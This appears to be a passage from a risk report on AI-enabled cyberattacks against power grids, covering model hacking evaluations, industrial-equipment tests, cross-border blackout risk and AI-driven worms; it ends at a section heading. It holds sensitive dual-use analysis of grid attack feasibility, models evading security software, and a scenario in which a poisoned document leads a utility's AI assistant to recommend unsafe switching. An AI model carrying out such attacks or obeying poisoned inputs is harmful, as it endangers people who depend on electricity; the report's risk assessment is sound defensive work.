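OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI reserves this level for models that, without human help, can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, was more cautious. Its evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully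 hardened ones. The disagreement may stem from different definitions of "hardened", since Zero Energy had strong security controls but nobody responding to alarms.

### Taking control of industrial equipment

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates a power plant. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can handle the plant's controllers. In May the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. As in The Last Ones, nobody was defending the network.

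Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. After breaking in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved equipment within minutes.

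The models were unfamiliar with the systems, which may be the most important detail. This was not much of an obstacle in this laboratory, although it might have been expected to slow an AI agent down, since industrial sites differ from one another and specialists are scarce. But a perfect score suggests that the scenarios were too easy to show the models' limits, and moving a piece of equipment is easier than damaging it.

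In a related test, Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking programmable logic controllers used by water utilities and other industries, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026). The American agencies' August 2026 warning concerned the same kind of device. Helping a human hacker is less demanding than carrying out an attack alone. Still, it could matter a great deal to a group that can break into networks but has never worked with pumps or turbines, like the attacker who failed to get into the water utility's industrial system in Monterrey.

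Frenos, another cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach particular objectives. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best American open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) succeeded in only 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 250, so chance can't explain the difference.

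The models in this study only had to write plans. In a real attack, a plan can fail when a device does not respond as expected, and the attacker must then work out why. Frenos also did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. But its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a relatively simple setup, and that better supporting software might have raised the scores.

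Booz Allen and Frenos both gain business when companies worry about attacks on industrial equipment. That is a reason to test their findings independently, especially Booz Allen's perfect score, but not to dismiss them. AISI does not sell defences, and its Cooling Tower result also shows an AI model completing an industrial attack without help. AISI obtained that result in May, before OpenAI released either Astra model.

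### Working while defenders watch

Hackers preparing a blackout would need to stay unnoticed, perhaps for weeks, but few tests measure how well AI systems can do this. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, is one that does. It tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications with a total of 110 known flaws, and on eight simulated company networks containing 156 computers. Some of the networks had security software or honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

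The best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into a web application and 31.7% of those that involved spreading through a network from an entry point. Some systems changed their methods to get past security software, and some found flaws the researchers had not known about. But they also set off honeypots and left warning signs for defenders. They often failed when a task required a long chain of steps, and a system that succeeded once might fail on the next run.

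These success rates are probably out of date, because the study appeared in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 is older than the models that solved Zero Energy. Models may not have become much stealthier since then, though. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose more on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%, and on simulated network attacks, from 94% to 100%.

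Comparing two models isn't enough to establish that stealth is a lasting weakness. Paul Shaver, who heads industrial security at the company Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. The stealth they need also depends on the victim. Volt Typhoon's hackers spent more than 300 days inside a small Massachusetts utility, so an agent might not need much stealth to remain in a similar network. Staying hidden would be harder in a large utility that monitors its control systems closely.

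The table sets out the main results.

| Test | Run by | Target | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April–May 2026 | AISI | Simulated company network, undefended | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | AISI | Simulated power plant, undefended | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AgentCyberRange, June 2026 | Fudan University | Web applications and company networks, some with defences | 16.1% and 31.7% of tasks |
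| Laboratory test, October 2026 | Booz Allen, which sells defences | Physical industrial equipment | All objectives in eight scenarios |
| Planning study, October 2026 | Frenos, which sells defences | Written plans for industrial attacks | About 90% of attempts |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | AISI | Simulated company network with stronger security, no defenders responding | 12 of 12 runs |

### How quickly are the models improving?

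AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the length grows 2.8-fold at the slower pace and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Results from METR, a non-profit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

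AISI's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with up to 100 million in its cyber ranges.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which would need nearly two years at the February pace, but Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview came out within seven months of each other. The comparison is rough because AISI has few long tasks and had timed experts on just over a third of the whole set, relying on estimates for the rest. In May, AISI did not know whether the two new models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. The Zero Energy result suggests that progress has continued, but AISI does not use its ranges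 to calculate the trend.

The trend also leaves out industrial equipment. Its tasks cover skills such as taking software apart to see how it works and finding flaws in websites. Developers can give models as much practice as they want at these skills on cheap copies of real software. They can't do the same with turbines and transformers, so models may improve more slowly at the physical part of an attack. Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen test show that models can do some of that part, but two results from different models and targets aren't enough to measure how quickly models are improving at it.

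### How far behind are open-weight models?

Safeguards help only as long as a developer controls access to its model. OpenAI can close the accounts of people who misuse Astra and make the model refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can enforce either measure on an open-weight model, because anyone can run it on their own computers and train it not to refuse. AISI's tests without safeguards therefore indicate what attackers could do once open-weight models are as capable as the models tested.

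The Frenos study gives the most direct comparison on industrial targets. The strongest foreign open-weight model produced a successful plan in 36.2% of attempts, compared with about 90% for the top three models. But it did better than three others that Frenos considered frontier models, which succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Without knowing which models those were, it is hard to tell whether they refused some requests or are worse at this kind of planning. The American open-weight models were much further behind the top three, so a single figure for how far open-weight models trail would be misleading.

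These scores don't show how many months the open-weight models trail by. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, a model six months behind can manage tasks roughly 40% as long as the leader can, and a model a year behind about 17% as long. Faster progress would widen this gap in task length even if the delay stayed the same, but an ability that only leading models have today would still become freely available after six months or a year.

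Many attackers don't need the best model. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The Polish wind and solar farms had devices with default passwords, which a model could try without being able to solve Zero Energy.

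### From a test range to a real grid

Even the most capable model in these tests attacked one target at a time. In the Johns Hopkins simulation, attackers who compromised 20% of the plants they tried had to try roughly 75 to black out the north-eastern United States. At Zero Energy's median cost of $168 per attempt, trying all 244 plants in the simulation would cost about $41,000, and many copies of the model could work at the same time. Coordinating the work across different plants and keeping it secret would be harder than paying for the AI.

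Real attackers would also have to find or steal the information about each site that the Frenos researchers supplied. In AgentCyberRange, telling GPT-5.5 more about its targets raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3% on tasks inside company networks and doubled it to 33% on web applications. Booz Allen's models handled unfamiliar equipment, but an agent could learn to operate a breaker without knowing whether opening it would cause cascading outages.

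On a test range, researchers can reset the system after a failed attempt. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. At a real plant, the first failure might alert the staff, who could then change passwords, disconnect remote access or switch to manual control. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt operations. That might be enough for an attacker who wanted only a brief local disruption, but it could reveal a much larger attack while it was still being prepared.

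Safety equipment is another reason that an AI agent that can control a machine in a test may not be able to cause a long blackout. If the agent gives a harmful command and a generator's protection works, the plant stops, but its operators can restart it, perhaps within hours. To keep the plant out of service for months, the agent would also have to defeat the protection. No published results show how often AI models can do this on the kinds of generator that supply a national grid, and none cover stopping operators from restoring power afterwards.

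The tests therefore give stronger evidence about some of the three chances that make up the plant compromise rate than about others. Zero Energy makes it plausible that AI could get attackers into control rooms much more often, at least at plants where nobody monitors the network. The Booz Allen test suggests that AI might also help them find generators they could damage. There is much less evidence that AI would help them overcome the generators' protection.

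Most of these tests also measure what AI can do alone, but real attackers can work alongside it. A government could have its own engineers handle the relays and generators, so it might be able to use a model that fails Cooling Tower on its own. A small group without such engineers would depend much more on the AI's industrial skills, so tests like Booz Allen's are a better guide to what that group could do.

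AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests. A more direct test for power grids would give an agent several different utilities to attack, with engineers in each control room trying to keep the power on. Researchers could then compare the agent's success rate with those of human teams working with and without the same AI model.

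## Could outages hit several countries at once?

Blackouts have crossed borders before, including the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada and the Iberian blackout. A week-long outage in several countries would be new. It could start with a cascading failure in a synchronous area the countries share, the failure of a product that many separate grids use, or one group's attacks on several grids at the same time. Electrical barriers work well against cascades but don't protect against flaws in shared software, where AI may help attackers most.

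### How a cruise ship split the European grid

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the River Ems so a new cruise ship could pass underneath. About half an hour later, more than 15 million households across western Europe lost power. UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, ran a system that supplied 450 million people in 23 countries. Its *Interim Report* (2006) called the event the most severe disturbance in UCTE's history, judged by the number of operators involved and the swing in frequency.

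E.ON Netz had planned to switch off the line at 1 a.m. the next day, and neighbouring operators had agreed to reduce power exports to the Netherlands for those hours, according to UCTE's *Final Report*. The shipyard then asked for the switch-off to happen three hours earlier, but by then market rules no longer allowed the operators to cut the exports. E.ON Netz agreed to the new time but told its neighbours only that evening. Its staff wrongly assumed from experience, without calculating, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion.

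Power shifted to other lines, including one between E.ON Netz's grid and that of its neighbour RWE. RWE's relays would trip that line at 2,100 amperes and E.ON Netz's at 3,000, but E.ON Netz's operators did not take the lower limit into account. At 22:10 they changed the connections at a substation, expecting the line's current to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67 and the line tripped. Within about 15 seconds, lines as far away as Croatia and Hungary had tripped and the wider grid had split into three parts.

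The western section, which stretched from Portugal into Germany, lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports. Its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Another 10,900 megawatts of generation then disconnected, mostly small plants and wind farms that the main operators did not directly control. Load shedding cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand and stopped the frequency from falling further.

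The north-eastern section had too much power. Its wind farms disconnected, which helped, but they reconnected automatically while the frequency was still too high. This overloaded lines in Poland and the Czech Republic, and UCTE saw a real danger that the grid would split again. Operators rejoined the three sections after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in under two hours. If the households averaged 2.5 people and all lost power for two hours, the disturbance caused about 3 million person-days without power, or 2% of the illustrative lower bound for a wide-area, long-duration outage.

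### What contains a cascade

Load shedding kept the western section from collapsing. Generators that fall out of step put mechanical strain on one another, but UCTE concluded that the grid had split quickly enough to avoid damaging equipment.

Direct-current links protected Britain and the Nordic countries from the disturbance, which had begun with a mistake in northern Germany. Both regions have their own synchronous areas, and the cables that join them to the continent do not pass on changes in frequency. The cable from France kept sending nearly 2,000 megawatts to England throughout the disturbance. But Morocco had an alternating-current link to Spain. When that link tripped, automatic switches cut off more than 300 megawatts of demand in Morocco, and the disturbance spread to Tunisia, where it caused a small power cut.

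Separation may protect the wider grid but leave the part that breaks away without power. In September 2003, Italy separated from the rest of the European grid and then had an almost complete blackout, according to the *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) by AEEG, the Italian energy regulator. The Iberian grid collapsed in a similar way in 2025, while nearly all of France kept its power.

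An attacker might try to exhaust these defences. In 2006, operators in the western section started about 16,800 megawatts of extra generation, almost all they had available, which would have left little to cover a second large loss that night. Even so, a blackout that left equipment intact would probably end within a week, though more slowly than past blackouts if no neighbouring grid still had power.

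### When failures share a cause

In 2006, many wind farms disconnected together because they had similar frequency limits, with no hacker involved. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail because of one shared weakness or event. The systems need not be electrically connected, so a common cause can produce failures on both sides of a direct-current link.

Some shared causes of blackouts act slowly. In *Why has it happened again?*, the power engineer Bialek (2024) counted seven major blackouts in the late summer and autumn of 2003, which affected 112 million people in five countries. In December 2003, he had asked whether the liberalisation of electricity markets was to blame. If it was, it raised the risk in many places without making them fail on the same day. An attack on shared equipment could also make grids in several countries fail on the same day.

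Suppose each of two countries has a 1% chance of a major blackout each year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both have one in the same year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each country's 1% annual risk, or 0.1%, comes from a shared cause that would black out both. The remaining 0.9% in each country is unrelated, so the chance of both failing separately in the same year is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The joint chance is therefore about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if the risks were entirely independent, although each country's own risk is still 1%. With more countries, the shared cause soon accounts for almost all of the joint risk.

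| Countries that all fail in one year | Chance if causes are unrelated | Chance if a tenth of the risk is shared | Increase | Part of the joint risk from the shared cause |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 times | Over 90% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 10 million times | Nearly 100% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much of the risk countries share. The table also understates how much a shared cause raises the chance of simultaneous outages. Two unrelated week-long blackouts in the same year would overlap only about 4% of the time, but an attack could start both on the same day. If only overlapping blackouts count, the shared cause makes blackouts in both countries about 260 times more likely, rather than eleven times.

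However, a shared flaw might not black out every country. Suppose it blacked out each country only half the time, because equipment and settings differed. It would have to occur twice as often, at 0.2% a year, to account for the same tenth of each country's risk. The chance of all five failing would then be about 0.0065% a year, a fifteenth of the figure in the table. Differences in equipment therefore help most against the widest outages, though the chance of all five failing would still be about 650,000 times higher than if all causes were unrelated.

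AI's effect depends on which part of the risk it increases. Doubling only the shared part would raise each country's yearly risk from 1% to 1.1%, a change too small for any government to notice, but it would double the five-country risk. Doubling only the unrelated part would nearly double each country's risk and hardly change the five-country risk.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The best real example of shared software failing worldwide was an accident on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update*, a briefing for the US Congress (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024). But CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies, and the crash disrupted airlines,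 banks, retailers and emergency services in many countries. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled more than 5,500 flights over the next few days.

The electricity stayed on. Six regional US grid operators reported normal operation, according to the trade newsletter Public Power Current, although one, ISO New England, said the failure had affected some of its internal systems. The *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, listed no outages from cybersecurity causes on the bulk power system in 2024.

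A commentary on the industry site Energy Central credits rules that required utilities to test the update before installing it. Because utilities did not accept updates automatically, they heard about the fault before they installed the update. It adds that losing a control centre would probably not have cut anyone's power, because utilities must keep a backup centre and practise switching to it every year. That is plausible when the grid is running normally, but if the grid is already under strain, operators who cannot see it may miss the start of a cascading failure, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

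CrowdStrike's update crashed computers at once, but an attacker could write a harmful update that behaved normally for several weeks and so might pass a utility's tests. CrowdStrike also supplied a repair, and some customers recovered just by restarting their computers several times. However, crashing a computer does not give an attacker control of the equipment it monitors. The CrowdStrike failure is strong evidence that one supplier can disrupt many countries within hours, but much weaker evidence that it could black them out.

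### Solar panels, batteries and the cloud

Equipment makers have more direct control over some newer parts of the grid. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and a device called an inverter converts it to the grid's alternating current. Manufacturers and installers often monitor, update and adjust inverters through a cloud service. An attacker who took over such a service could send commands to inverters in many countries without breaking into any utility.

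*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the industry association SolarPower Europe commissioned from the consultancy DNV, used simulations that suggested control of 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could have significant consequences for the European grid. The finding is more credible because an industry association has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of its own products. More than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, each control much more than 3 gigawatts. European rules make operators responsible for security, but the "operator" of a rooftop system is often a homeowner.

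Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that six Chinese inverter suppliers could shut down Europe's grid. He wrote in *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025) that they controlled more than 219 gigawatts of inverters in Europe, and that Spain's grid had collapsed after losing 2.2 gigawatts.

The events of 2006 are a reason for doubt. Western Europe lost 9 gigawatts of imports and then nearly 11 gigawatts of generation, and its grid survived. Spain's grid later collapsed after a smaller loss because its voltage was already too high. The effect of an attack would therefore depend on the state of each grid at the time, and on the hour, since solar panels produce nothing at night. According to experts in DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026), Chinese inverters are unlikely to cause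 a Europe-wide blackout but could disrupt particular regions. A commentary by the International Energy Agency (2026) gives a wider range, from local disruptions to lengthy blackouts.

Cloud platforms can reach even further than manufacturers. One platform monitors 195 gigawatts of solar capacity in 190 countries, about a tenth of the world's total, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers could hack smart solar systems*. Researchers found a serious flaw in its software in 2024. But a platform can't always control the devices it monitors, and the grid researcher Andreas Ulbig thought it would be hard to coordinate enough attacks to trigger the grid's safety mechanisms. TechRadar's *Millions of solar power systems could be at risk of cyber attacks* describes further weaknesses in inverters, cloud services and monitoring platforms, so the problem is not limited to one company.

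Batteries raise a similar concern, because attackers could make many of them charge or discharge together. *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (Batteries International, 2026) summarises a study in which Centrii, a security company, modelled such attacks. Centrii estimated that attackers could destabilise the Texas grid by controlling 5.4% of its batteries, but would need to control 29% in Britain. It also estimated a 92% chance of a major attack on battery systems within five years.

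Centrii sells help with these risks, and its model can't yet be checked against a real case because no major attack on a grid's batteries has occurred. Its figures also imply a short outage in Britain. It estimated the damage there at £2–10 billion, or about $40–200 for each of 67 million people. GovAI's estimate implies that a blackout costs $143 per person per day, so Centrii's range would correspond to a blackout of roughly seven hours to a day and a half.

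### Would more suppliers help?

Buying from more suppliers reduces the number of devices that one flaw can reach, but it helps less if each supplier is still large enough to cause an outage. Suppose attackers had a 0.5% chance each year of taking over any given manufacturer. With a dozen manufacturers, they would have about a 6% chance of taking over at least one. With a single manufacturer, the risk would be only 0.5%, but a takeover would expose every device. Diversity makes a continent-wide failure less likely but may make regional failures more frequent.

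Governments have focused mostly on where equipment comes from. The European Commission has barred EU-funded projects from using certain inverters from countries it considers high-risk, mainly China. The rule was due to take effect for grid-connected projects in November 2026, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Abnett, Twidale and Chestney report in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* that it could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity. However, the rule does not remove inverters already installed in Europe.

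The American approach covers some equipment that is already installed. In August 2026, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) gave the energy secretary power to block purchases of foreign-made equipment that poses an undue risk, and to order utilities to isolate or replace any they have already installed. The order applies to inverters, batteries and remote access, but not to local distribution networks, where most rooftop solar systems connect.

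Neither measure would deal with an accidental flaw in a trusted supplier's product. SolarPower Europe recommended limits on remote control from outside the EU, and also security requirements for anyone who can remotely control more than a critical amount of capacity. Those requirements come closer to addressing the shared weakness, because a hacker can misuse a European company's cloud service as easily as a Chinese one's.

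### How AI changes the shared risk

pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reports that AI-assisted research uncovered a flaw of this kind, which could have let attackers shut down large numbers of small solar inverters together. The researchers told the manufacturer in November 2025, and it expected to need about three months to fix the problem. The researchers published their results in March 2026. If criminals or a hostile state had found the flaw first, they might have had those months, or longer, to use it.

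Searching a product for flaws takes an attacker the same effort whether customers in one country or fifty use it, and AI reduces that effort. Defenders also benefit when many customers share a product, because one fix can protect them all, but only once they install it.

AI may also weaken the protection that varied equipment provides, since the models in Booz Allen's laboratory handled systems they had not seen before. In the five-country example, suppose AI raised the chance that a shared flaw would black out any given country from 50% to 80%. Each country's yearly risk would rise only from 1% to 1.06%, but the chance of all five failing together would rise tenfold.

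AI can rewrite code for another country's controllers, but it can't change how much spare generation that country has during an attack or whether its operators can run the grid by hand. These differences between countries would probably matter more as attackers' software improved.

The spread of AI inside utilities could create another shared weakness. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical grid operator that uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document or update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. Otherwise independent organisations could all be exposed if they used the same model or data. Requiring a person to approve every switching action would help only if that person had the time and information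 to spot the mistake.

### Attacking separate grids together

Attackers who can't find a shared weakness could prepare a separate campaign against each country. Different languages, companies and equipment would add work, but AI agents could do it in parallel. Better attackers would raise the chance of blackouts in several countries by a larger factor than the chance of a blackout in one. In the Johns Hopkins simulation, doubling the plant compromise rate from 10% to 20% raised the chance of a blackout from 7% to about 60%. The table applies those odds to five similar grids, assuming that success in one has no effect on the others.

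| Outcome of five campaigns | At a 10% plant compromise rate | At a 20% plant compromise rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one blackout | 30% | 99% |
| At least two | 4% | 91% |
| All five | 0.0002% | 7% |

The middle row matters most because an outage in several countries requires only two successes. The figure in that row rises more than twentyfold, compared with 8.5-fold for a single country. These figures are optimistic for the attackers because the simulation leaves out detection and real grids differ in how easily they fail.

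Attacks on five countries would be harder to keep secret than an attack on one. If each campaign had a 20% chance of being discovered before the chosen day, all five would stay secret only about a third of the time. One discovery could help protect the other countries, but only if governments and companies quickly shared what they found, including with countries they do not fully trust. Attackers would also need working access everywhere on the same day, and might have to strike some grids when demand was low and spare capacity was plentiful.

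If attacks blacked out several countries at once, each blackout could last longer than it would alone, because neighbours that might have sent power and crews would need them at home. The countries might also all be waiting for transformers from the same few factories.

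## Could self-spreading AI malware cause a cyber pandemic?

Attackers who want to strike several countries on the same day could release a worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, instead of preparing a separate campaign for each country. Two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, disabled office computers in dozens of countries in 2017, but the power stayed on almost everywhere. AI could make worms harder to stop, because fixing one flaw would no longer be enough. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only on small test networks without defences.

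### What counts as a cyber pandemic?

The phrase "cyber pandemic" became popular in 2020, during the first months of Covid-19. Gil Shwed, who then ran the Israeli security company Check Point, warned of "the cyber pandemic that is coming" (Security Boulevard, 2020). In a World Economic Forum article, *What the COVID-19 pandemic teaches us about cybersecurity*, Davis (2020) predicted an attack that would spread faster and further than any biological virus.

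A cyber pandemic, in the strict sense, is a self-spreading attack that disables computers across many countries and sectors faster than people can repair them. Used loosely, the term could also cover any surge in cybercrime. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 does not meet the strict definition because it did not copy itself from one computer to another.

Davis imagined malware that wiped 15% of infected devices and permanently disabled another 5%. Davis based these shares on the course of Covid-19, so they don't show how real malware would behave. The scenario is more useful for showing why repairs would be slow. Davis calculated that replacing 5% of the world's connected devices would take about 71 million new ones. Factories could not make that many quickly, and technicians would have a long queue of other devices to patch or reinstall.

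### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, locking computers and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack's effect on England's health service. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, most of which run hospitals. WannaCry locked devices at only 34 of them, while others shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The disruption lasted a week and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

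A security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more devices on the first evening by activating a kill switch, a built-in way to turn the worm off. That was lucky, since an attacker can leave out such a switch. But ordinary maintenance would have protected the victims. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and the health service's digital agency had sent urgent warnings in March and April to patch them.

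NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, and the worm was probably meant to spread only through internal networks. But multinational companies' internal networks connected their Ukrainian offices to offices in other countries. The worm reached around 60 countries, according to Fortune's *Ukraine Power Company Says It Was Hit by a Second Cyber Attack* (2017).

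NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its creators had no way to restore victims' data. Minárik puts the worldwide losses at more than $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give a combined figure of more than $14 billion for NotPetya and WannaCry, which would leave roughly $4 billion for WannaCry.

Most of NotPetya's cost fell on companies it never infected. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported losses of about $1.8 billion in total. They estimated that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, concentrated among those with few alternative suppliers.

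Recovery times varied widely. Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that the shipping company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job its chairman said would normally take six months. Maersk's staff worked by hand in the meantime, and the volume of goods it handled fell by only about 20%. FedEx's European delivery business was still using manual processes six weeks after the attack.

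Neither worm caused a cyber pandemic in the strict sense. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers, about a fortieth of the number that CrowdStrike's update crashed. NotPetya overwhelmed repair efforts at some companies for weeks, but most of the computers it damaged were in one country.

### Why the power stayed on

Both worms reached power companies. Fortune (2017) reported that the Spanish energy companies Iberdrola and Gas Natural told staff during the WannaCry attack to turn off their computers or disconnect them from the internet. T&D World's *Utility Companies Among Those Impacted by Ransomware Attack* lists both companies among the affected energy companies, none of which were in North America.

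In West Bengal, India, WannaCry infected the electricity distributor's local offices and disrupted billing for around 800,000 households, according to The Express Tribune's *Indian state power company's computers hit by ransomware attack*. That is more than three times the number of customers who lost power in Ukraine in 2015, but these households kept their electricity. The company told NDTV that the attack had no effect on its overall operations.

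NotPetya hit Ukraine's national grid operator, Ukrenergo, early in the outbreak, and a different virus hit it two days later. Neither interrupted the power supply. Customer services at Kyivenergo, which supplied Kyiv with electricity and heat, were still limited on 29 June, according to the Kyiv Post. The most worrying effect on an energy site was at Chernobyl, where the radiation monitoring system went offline.

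Electricity keeps flowing when a utility's billing computer fails. A closed breaker stays closed until a relay or a command opens it, and a power plant's own controllers can keep the plant running without the company's email. WannaCry and NotPetya locked or erased ordinary Windows computers and had no instructions for operating grid equipment. Like the CrowdStrike failure, they could have caused more trouble if they had disabled control-room screens while the grid was under strain.

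The two worms are therefore good evidence that a country can lose many office computers without losing power, but weaker evidence about a worm designed to attack the grid. In 2016, Russian military intelligence had already used malware in Kyiv that could open breakers, but it did not spread by itself from company to company.

### When does a worm keep spreading?

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a study of ransomware, applies the idea to computers. The basic number assumes that no machine has any protection, while the effective number allows for partial protection and for defenders' response. A simple version of the effective number is:

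**New infections per infected machine = machines reached × share that is vulnerable × chance of success**

"Machines reached" is the number of machines that an infected machine tries to attack before somebody disconnects or cleans it. If the result is above one, each round of infections is larger than the last and the worm keeps growing, while below one it dies out. At 0.5, for example, the first infected machine leads to an average of one more infection in total.

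Suppose a worm uses a single flaw, as WannaCry did, and 10% of machines have that flaw. If each infected machine reaches 100 others, and half of its attacks on vulnerable machines succeed, it infects five more. If companies patch nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines, that number falls to 0.5 and the outbreak ends.

Now suppose an AI-driven worm can also use weak passwords, bad settings and other flaws. Another 30% of machines have one of these weaknesses, so 40% are vulnerable altogether. The worm succeeds only a quarter of the time because it has to work out each attack for itself. The table shows how the same patch would affect each worm.

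| Situation | Machines reached | Share vulnerable | Chance of success | New infections per infected machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed worm, before the patch | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Fixed worm, after the patch | 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| AI-driven worm, before the patch | 100 | 40% | 25% | 10 |
| AI-driven worm, after the patch | 100 | 31% | 25% | 7.75 |
| AI-driven worm, after the patch and with faster clean-up | 10 | 31% | 25% | 0.78 |

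The patch ends the fixed worm's spread but cuts the AI-driven worm's reproduction number by less than a quarter. To stop the AI-driven worm by fixing weaknesses alone, companies would have to reduce the vulnerable share from 40% to below 4%. As the last row shows, even an adaptable worm may die out if defenders find infected machines quickly or divide their networks so that each machine can reach only a few others.

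These inputs are all invented, but the difference between the two worms is real. *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) fitted an epidemic model to records of WannaCry's spread. In that model, a computer recovers when someone patches the one flaw the worm uses. A patched computer might still be open to an AI-driven worm through some other weakness. NotPetya could already enter some patched computers by using passwords it had collected from unpatched ones, so the patch that would have stopped WannaCry did not fully protect companies from NotPetya.

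A worm with a high reproduction number may still leave many devices uninfected. According to Davis, the number of devices infected by the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm infected more than 75,000 devices in ten minutes. Starting from one device, constant doubling at that rate would have taken it past 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Its spread must have slowed well before the ten minutes were over, as happens with every worm once it has infected most of the machines it can.

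### A worm that plans its own attacks

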